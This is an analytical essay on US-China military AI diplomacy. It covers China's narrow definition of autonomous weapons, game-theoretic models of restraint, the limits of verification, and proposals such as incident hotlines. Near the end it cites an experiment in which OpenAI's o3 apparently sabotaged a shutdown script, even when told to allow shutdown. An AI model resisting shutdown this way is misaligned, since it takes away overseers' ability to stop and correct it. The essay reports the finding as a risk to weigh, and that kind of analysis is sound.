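The Lieber Institute argues that China's narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it wants to ban allows it to express strong humanitarian principles while keeping autonomous weapons that people supervise. Chinese delegates call this a balance between principle and legitimate security needs. On this reading, China's position is consistent because the weapons it is building fall outside the ban it supports.

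If that is right, we would expect China to keep its definition fixed as the technology improves, avoid commitments that go beyond it, and make its promises in general terms. China has done roughly that. It has kept to the five features it set out in 2022, and it abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in December 2025.

The accounts of the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen also leave room for AI weapons. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". That wording seems to leave out smaller actions, such as a drone destroying one truck. In the official Chinese account from Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could refer to a chatbot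 as easily as to a missile. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

This explanation shows how China can urge restraint and build weapons without contradicting itself, but not why it proposes a ban. Russia also builds autonomous weapons, and it rejects a ban. China's proposal earns it some goodwill from the many developing countries that want a treaty, which may be reason enough, though fear may also be a motive.

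### A fear that China won't act on alone

Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argue that when China judges its forces inadequate against new American capabilities, it is forced to make up the difference. They also recommend joint rules, but don't suggest that China should hold back its own build-up first.

If Chinese leaders share this fear, we would expect Chinese experts to express it to one another as well as to foreigners, and China's offers to depend on what the United States does. Both are true. Chinese experts write in Chinese-language journals, which few foreigners read, that they worry about AI finding China's missiles or failing in battle. China's most specific commitment, its 2024 agreement with the United States that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, addresses the danger its experts fear most and binds both countries equally. China probably gave up little by agreeing,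 since there is no public evidence that it planned to give such decisions to software.

A frightened government should also want a way to check that its rival is complying. China's space treaty included no way to do this, and its AI papers leave each country to apply the rules itself. China may have an honest reason, since software is hard to inspect, but it could still propose something smaller, such as a joint description of how each army tests its weapons. A worried army would probably also spend money on safeguards. The PLA requests that CSET has described include little about testing, but this is weak evidence because the researchers weren't looking specifically for safeguards.

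Ding and Jiang are worried less about AI in general than about American superiority in it, and a rule that slowed the United States would ease that worry. China could therefore make the same proposal in the same words whether it was sincerely afraid or only wanted time to catch up.

### The United States under the same test

The United States also calls for responsible use while it accelerates its military AI development. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In February 2023 Washington published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It is voluntary and does not prohibit any weapon. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China has not.

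China and the United States both endorsed a general statement at the 2023 international summit on military AI in The Hague. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, the United States supported a more detailed statement, but China declined to endorse it. Both countries declined to endorse the statement at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain.

Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before Trump and Xi talked about human control in Shenzhen. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent saw no conflict between the race and the limits, which he called "two very different" matters. "We must stay ahead," he said. Trump wanted "moderate regulations", but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". A Chinese official could have defended the 2025 white paper with almost the same argument as Bessent's.

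Each of the five explanations has an American counterpart:

- **Slowing a rival:** Washington limits China's access to advanced chips, which does more to hold a competitor back than any proposal China has made in Geneva. It does this openly, by export controls.
- **Bargaining from strength:** Trump has talked of "joint guardrails", but his administration hasn't said which weapon it would trade for them.
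- **Divided institutions:** Under Joe Biden, the State Department gathered signatures for the political declaration while the Pentagon was trying to field thousands of autonomous drones. Today Senator Mark Kelly wants to write human responsibility into law, and his two bills have not passed.
- **Narrow promises:** The directive asks for "appropriate" judgement and leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. Hegseth's monthly board can waive internal rules that cause delay, and a directive is an internal rule.
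- **Fear of stopping alone:** Robert Work's worry in 2016 about rivals with faster machines is the fear that Ding and Jiang have about the United States.

American space policy looks similar. Eight days after China and Russia proposed their treaty in 2008, the US Navy shot down a failing American satellite. When Washington gave up destructive anti-satellite tests in 2022, it had already shown twice that it could hit a satellite, so it no longer much needed the tests. China had done the same with nuclear tests in 1996.

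Other countries also prefer commitments that don't bind them. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted a binding law in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Løvold says the American delegation joined Russia in weakening the text, but diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, were looking for a compromise. The United States cited the conversation between Trump and Xi as progress and remained reluctant to accept a treaty.

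China calls for a legal ban, which the United States does not, so the gap between what China proposes and what it builds looks larger. China also has not published a rule that limits its own army. The American rules may be weak, but journalists can read them, senators can try to strengthen them, and a company such as Anthropic can argue with the Pentagon in public. If the Party loosened a rule for the PLA, outsiders might never find out, and nobody in China could challenge the change in court.

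### Which explanations fit best

The table sets the most informative evidence against each explanation. A dash means that the evidence doesn't help either way.

| Evidence | Slowing a rival | Bargaining | Divided institutions | Narrow promise | Fear, but not alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2008 space draft spared China's own missile | For | Against | – | For | Against |
| China signed the 1996 test ban although it was far behind | Against | – | – | Against | For |
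| The foreign ministry was silent for twelve days in 2007 | – | – | For | – | – |
| The proposed AI ban covers almost no real weapon | Against | – | – | For | Against |
| The 2025 white paper joins both policies in one sentence | – | – | Against | For | For |
| China names nothing it would trade | – | Against | – | For | – |
| Chinese experts express the same fears at home | – | – | – | – | For |

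The best explanation is that China's promise of restraint is narrow, and the test ban is the only serious evidence against it. The second-best explanation is fear of American weapons, which supplies the motive that the first lacks. The two are compatible, because a government that is worried about American weapons and does not intend to stop first would naturally propose a ban that requires it to give up nothing. Together they explain most of what China has said about military AI since 2018.

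The wish to slow a stronger rival ranks third among the explanations. It is the best explanation for the space treaty, but it does not explain an AI ban that would slow nobody. Divided institutions rank fourth because they explain particular embarrassments better than the policy itself. Bargaining, at least in the form NATO used, ranks last. This ranking depends on a few episodes, and a reader who gave more weight to space than to the test ban could reasonably put the wish to slow a rival second.

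Public evidence can't show whether China urges restraint because it fears the United States, wants to slow it down, or plans to bargain later, since these motives can lead to the same proposals. A Chinese offer to give up one of its own advantages would help distinguish them. China is strong in cheap drones, so a proposal to limit drone swarms, with some way to verify compliance, would be very hard to explain as a trick to hold back the Americans. If China instead lost interest in a protocol once Russia stopped blocking one, Dodge and Hochberg's argument would be much more convincing.

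## Whether the United States and China could restrain each other

Two governments can keep an agreement without knowing each other's motives, as long as each expects to lose by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that is likely. For military AI, the answer depends mostly on which use the agreement covers and how quickly the United States and China could each catch the other cheating.

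### Two games

In the table, the United States and China each choose whether to hold back on some military use of AI or to race. Each pair of numbers ranks the result for the two countries from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American number first. The choice is a prisoner's dilemma if both countries want an advantage, and an assurance game if both want only safety.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: China holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: China races | Assurance game: China holds back | Assurance game: China races |
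|---|---|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with the outcome they rank 2, although both would have preferred the one they rank 3. In the assurance game, both will hold back if they trust each other, but a small doubt can be enough to make them race. Suppose that Washington wants only safety, treats the rankings as measures of how much it values each outcome, and sees a 30 percent chance that China wants an advantage and will race regardless. It then makes sense for Washington to hold back only if a China that also wants safety would do so at least 71 percent of the time. Beijing has to make the same calculation about Washington.

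If Qi is right that each country wants to change the balance in its own favour, the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. There is some evidence for this. PLA officers write about overtaking the United States, and Frudd reports that Trump told journalists after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins". (His administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.)

But Qi also writes that each side fears falling behind and treats the other's deployments as pressure, which is an ordinary security dilemma. He calls the contest for advantage "a classic zero-sum dynamic", which can't be right if both countries could "win the race but lose security". In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is always the other's gain, so there would be nothing to negotiate. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Fujimoto and Benz cite, based his theory of arms control on the idea that even enemies share an interest in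 avoiding some outcomes.

Wanting an advantage creates a prisoner's dilemma only if a country could gain one by racing while the other held back. Neither country would gain much by letting software launch nuclear weapons, and neither gains when a faulty drone flies at a destroyer, so those are probably assurance games. A swarm that could decide a battle for Taiwan is different, because the PLA and the Pentagon would each like to be the only one to have it. Qi is probably right about swarms and targeting software but too pessimistic about nuclear command and peacetime accidents, where he himself sees a basis for cooperation.

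### How quickly cheating comes to light

Even a prisoner's dilemma can end in restraint if the countries face the same choice repeatedly, because each can then punish the other for cheating. Suppose both hold back until one catches the other racing, and both race from then on. Let T be the reward for cheating, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual racing. Let n be the number of rounds before the victim notices, and d the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives to the next round compared with this one.

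A country that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A cheat gets T for n rounds and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − d^n) + P·d^n]/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

d^n ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, the right-hand side is one half. A government's d must be at least 0.5 if cheating is detected after one round, and at least about 0.79 if detection takes three. The table also covers cases where cheating wins a decisive lead and where mutual racing is a disaster.

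| Rounds before cheating is seen | d needed with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 | d needed if cheating wins a decisive lead (T = 10) | d needed if mutual racing is a disaster (P = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The pattern does not depend on the exact amounts, which are arbitrary. Restraint is harder when violations are slow to detect and the gain from getting ahead is large, and easier when both governments fear a mutual race. Evidence that military AI causes accidents can therefore help an agreement even if both governments still want to win.

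Washington may also take longer than Beijing to detect cheating, since leaks and budget hearings would probably expose American violations sooner. If Beijing needed one year to notice and Washington needed three, the United States would keep the agreement with a d of 0.5, but China would need a d of 0.79. Xi, who has no term limit, may well give the future more weight than an American president whose successor might tear up the agreement. But this is a guess about leaders, and it can't replace verification.

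The formula also leaves out false accusations. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that one government wrongly concluded the other was cheating, and both then raced, the agreement would more likely than not collapse within seven years. Real governments would try to discuss the suspicion before racing, so they need a channel for those talks.

### What inspectors could count

Cold War negotiators tended to limit the things each side could observe, even when other things worried them more. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Warheads would have been a better measure of the danger, but satellites could only count silos and submarine tubes and couldn't see inside a missile. Both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them, and they set up a commission where officials could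 raise suspicions in private. A 1979 treaty, which the United States never ratified, counted every missile of a given type as having several warheads once a country had tested that type with several, so nobody had to open a missile to check.

Later treaties allowed on-site inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years. Under a 1991 treaty, American crews cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for Russian satellites to photograph.

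Soviet cheating was easier to catch when other countries could check compliance. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Moscow did not admit this until 1992. The Soviet Union also built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and after years of denials Moscow conceded the violation and dismantled it.

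Military AI looks more like biology than radar. According to Fujimoto and Benz, even researchers who look inside neural networks to explain their behavior have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson proposes a way to rank possible causes of an AI crisis, and three American and Chinese experts reply. One of them, Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, describes a "double-distinguishability problem". Software that can attack networks is likely to be in both civilian and military systems. Even among military drones or satellites, an observer can hardly tell which ones use AI, and inspecting them more closely could reveal their weaknesses.

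| What an agreement might limit | What the other side could check | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | Launch trucks and large carrier aircraft | Whether the software chooses targets |
| Computing power | Large data centres, sales of advanced chips | What the chips are calculating |
| Drones near missile bases or submarines | Drones that the base or fleet detects | Drones that it misses |
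| Human approval of strikes | Records after an incident, if the owner shares them | Whether the officer thought before approving |
| AI in nuclear command | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar who also replies to Sisson, sees the problem in the fourth row. Because human approval is often a formality, he thinks governments should have to demonstrate that humans are really in control. He suggests logging cases in which a system behaves differently from what its operators expected, such as a drone that misidentifies a target. An army could keep such logs at little risk, but sharing them with a rival would be much harder.

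The Cold War rule about missile types could in principle apply to drones. If an army tested one model in an autonomous attack, every drone of that model would count as autonomous. But a missile test is visible from far away, whereas engineers can test targeting software indoors and load it onto another model overnight. The rule might work for a large aircraft that carries a hundred small drones, but it would hardly work for the small drones.

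Some agreements don't need inspectors. If neither country gains by breaking a promise, it can be worth making even though nobody can check it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Biden and Xi's promise in Peru in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons is probably of this kind. Four months before China agreed to it, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) explained why the promise didn't appeal to China. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 nuclear review, and Britain and France had joined it that year, so Washington seemed to be coaxing China into a promise that required nothing new of the United States.

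An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed that Trump and Xi extend the promise to other nuclear powers and have their officials work out how to implement and verify it. Russia would be the most important addition. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Bessent spoke of a "very robust discussion" about containing their growth. But News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) does not mention AI in its account of the three leaders' declaration.

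The dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 is broader and vaguer. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both governments promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and promise a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by" November, and China's State Council said "in" November.

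Early that month Bessent told an American audience that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel. He expected them to share good practices in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). By late November there was still no clear public sign of a formal session or a working channel.

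Bessent also gave a stricter version of the Shenzhen understanding than the one about major operations. In the same interview he said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which would rule out the Harpy and many ships' defences. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that such an understanding needs to define clearly which decisions belong to people.

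The United States tightened its limits on China's access to chips in the same week as the summit. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the National Security Council wrote the new rule with the Treasury, whose secretary, Bessent, also leads the AI dialogue. The two policies can be consistent, since Washington and Moscow also talked about arms while they restricted trade. But the rule gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to slow China down, and many Americans have a similar suspicion about China's proposals.

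### The wider forums

Only 35 of the 85 governments at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 signed its voluntary statement, and China and the United States both declined. Two months earlier, China abstained on the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, and the United States voted against it.

The Geneva conference of November 2026 was a chance to do more, since the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons review it only once every five years. Their expert group had prepared "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations. About 100 states wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to *'Killer robots':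 Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection was enough to reduce the outcome to the two-year mandate. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, quotes UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu calling the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceding that others would see the glass as half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

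States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without the objectors, as they did with landmines in 1997. China, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty. A similar treaty might shame some armies and discourage some manufacturers, but it wouldn't change the incentives for the three countries that matter most.

An agreement between only Washington and Beijing would leave Russia free to build the weapons they had limited. That is a serious problem for a limit on swarms, because both countries might want swarms to face a Russian army that has them. It matters much less for rules about how American and Chinese ships behave when they meet.

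### Proposals that need little trust

American and Chinese experts have worked on such rules since October 2019 in Track II talks run by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They found that they needed to define terms first, so each side wrote its own list. The American one is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), they still had no agreed glossary in October 2025, and the American list lacked "meaningful human control", which the Chinese side had begun to define. Even two of the Chinese participants use "red lines" differently in their replies to Sisson. Sun means the military uses of AI that both countries should forbid, while Xiao means the sensitive subjects on which they can't cooperate.

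The most developed proposal is a channel for AI incidents. Qi wants it only to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. Officials would quickly exchange a few facts, such as when the anomaly happened, what it affected, how sure they are of the cause and what they have done to contain it. They would leave blame for later. This is sensible because each country benefits if the other doesn't mistake a fault for an attack.

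The difficulty with a hotline is getting someone to answer. When American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A Chinese officer who needs permission from above to speak may be no help when there are only minutes to act. The September channel also grew out of trade talks, and a line between economic officials wouldn't help a destroyer captain. Kahl adds that the two countries should agree on how to authenticate messages and promise never to fake each other's voice or text, which AI can now imitate.

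Kahl also suggests that each country notify the other of exercises with drone swarms and report afterwards what it learned about safety. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other similar notice of missile launches. Satellites could detect a large unannounced exercise, so this is one of the few proposals that the other side could partly check.

Exchanging test standards is more contentious. Kahl would share principles and the way engineers document their tests, but no code. There is a loose precedent from the 1960s, when American officials openly described the electronic locks on their nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy them. But a lock only prevents unauthorized use, whereas better testing also makes a drone better at fighting. The Pentagon would be right to hesitate before teaching the PLA how to make its swarms reliable, but it could reasonably share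 methods for testing whether a system stops when told to.

Another of Kahl's proposals covers peacetime encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts a patrol aircraft. Both countries would promise that a person must authorize any use of weapons. Nobody could inspect the software, but a shot in peacetime is hard to hide, and the country that fired it would be blamed whether or not a person had authorized it. Ships' defences would need an exception or a clear rule. A CNAS commentary (2022) noted that the defensive systems of ships that might confront each other did not require a human decision, although nuclear command in both countries still did.

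Kahl's proposal that both countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications would do the most for nuclear stability, but it is also the hardest to achieve. Sun points out that the same missiles, bombers and satellite links often serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and that separating them is often technically infeasible. If so, a strict pledge would cover many of the links that the PLA plans to break in a conventional war, and many Chinese links that the Pentagon would want to break. If the two countries refused, they could still put the few systems that serve only nuclear forces off limits, provided that each was willing to tell the other which ones those are.

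### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg think that any agreement to limit AI would be a disaster for the United States. They accuse China of planning to cheat, and they argue that there is nothing to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein without changing anything an inspector could count. In their view, computing time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, according to their own note, from ideas that came up in one author's conversation with it. They would rather the United States deny China chips and chipmaking tools and develop AI as fast as possible.

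This is a strong argument against a ceiling on AI capability, and Kahl, who favours talks, accepts much of it. It is weaker against the proposals above, which limit conduct rather than capability. For example, a phone call about a stray drone can help a captain even if the United States cannot inspect China's models.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on controlling some of the things they say can't be controlled. Export controls work only if officials can find out where chips go. Dodge and Hochberg admit that officials often can't, and describe a case in Singapore in which prosecutors charged three men with lying about the destination of servers containing Nvidia chips. Stopping a shipment is easier than inspecting a data centre inside China, but if enforcement improved as much as the two want, it would produce the kind of information about chips that an agreement on large data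 centres would need.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical cases support a different point from the one they intend. They acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was breaking the Versailles Treaty, which limited its forces after the First World War, and they blame the lack of political will to respond. In the formula, n was small, but no punishment followed. This supports their pessimism about treaties but has little to do with whether AI is visible. Any agreement on military AI would need each government to decide in advance how it would respond to a violation.

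A limit can favour one side, but which side depends on its form. A freeze would keep the United States ahead, while a ceiling on the largest models would let China catch up. Washington could refuse a ceiling and offer a freeze. Beijing would probably decline, although it accepted something close to a freeze when it signed the nuclear test ban.

Dodge and Hochberg mention a risk of going as fast as possible but don't weigh it. They cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such models is incredibly important, but the experiment is also a reason not to hurry them into weapons. In the table's terms, they assume that winning is worth a great deal and that mutual racing is bearable. Anyone who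 doubts either assumption should want more restraint than they do.

Some strategists would replace agreements with threats. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", which Fujimoto and Benz describe, any country that tried to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage its efforts. This threat supplies the punishment that the Versailles powers lacked, but it doesn't help governments detect such attempts. A government that misread a rival's ordinary data centre as one and sabotaged it would start a conflict by mistake.

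Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American advantage in chips and chipmaking tools has a half-life of five to ten years, and they take this as a reason to tighten controls now. It could equally be a reason to negotiate now. Easier access to chips is one of the few things Washington could offer in exchange for a Chinese concession on military AI, and the offer will be worth less each year as China learns to make its own chips.
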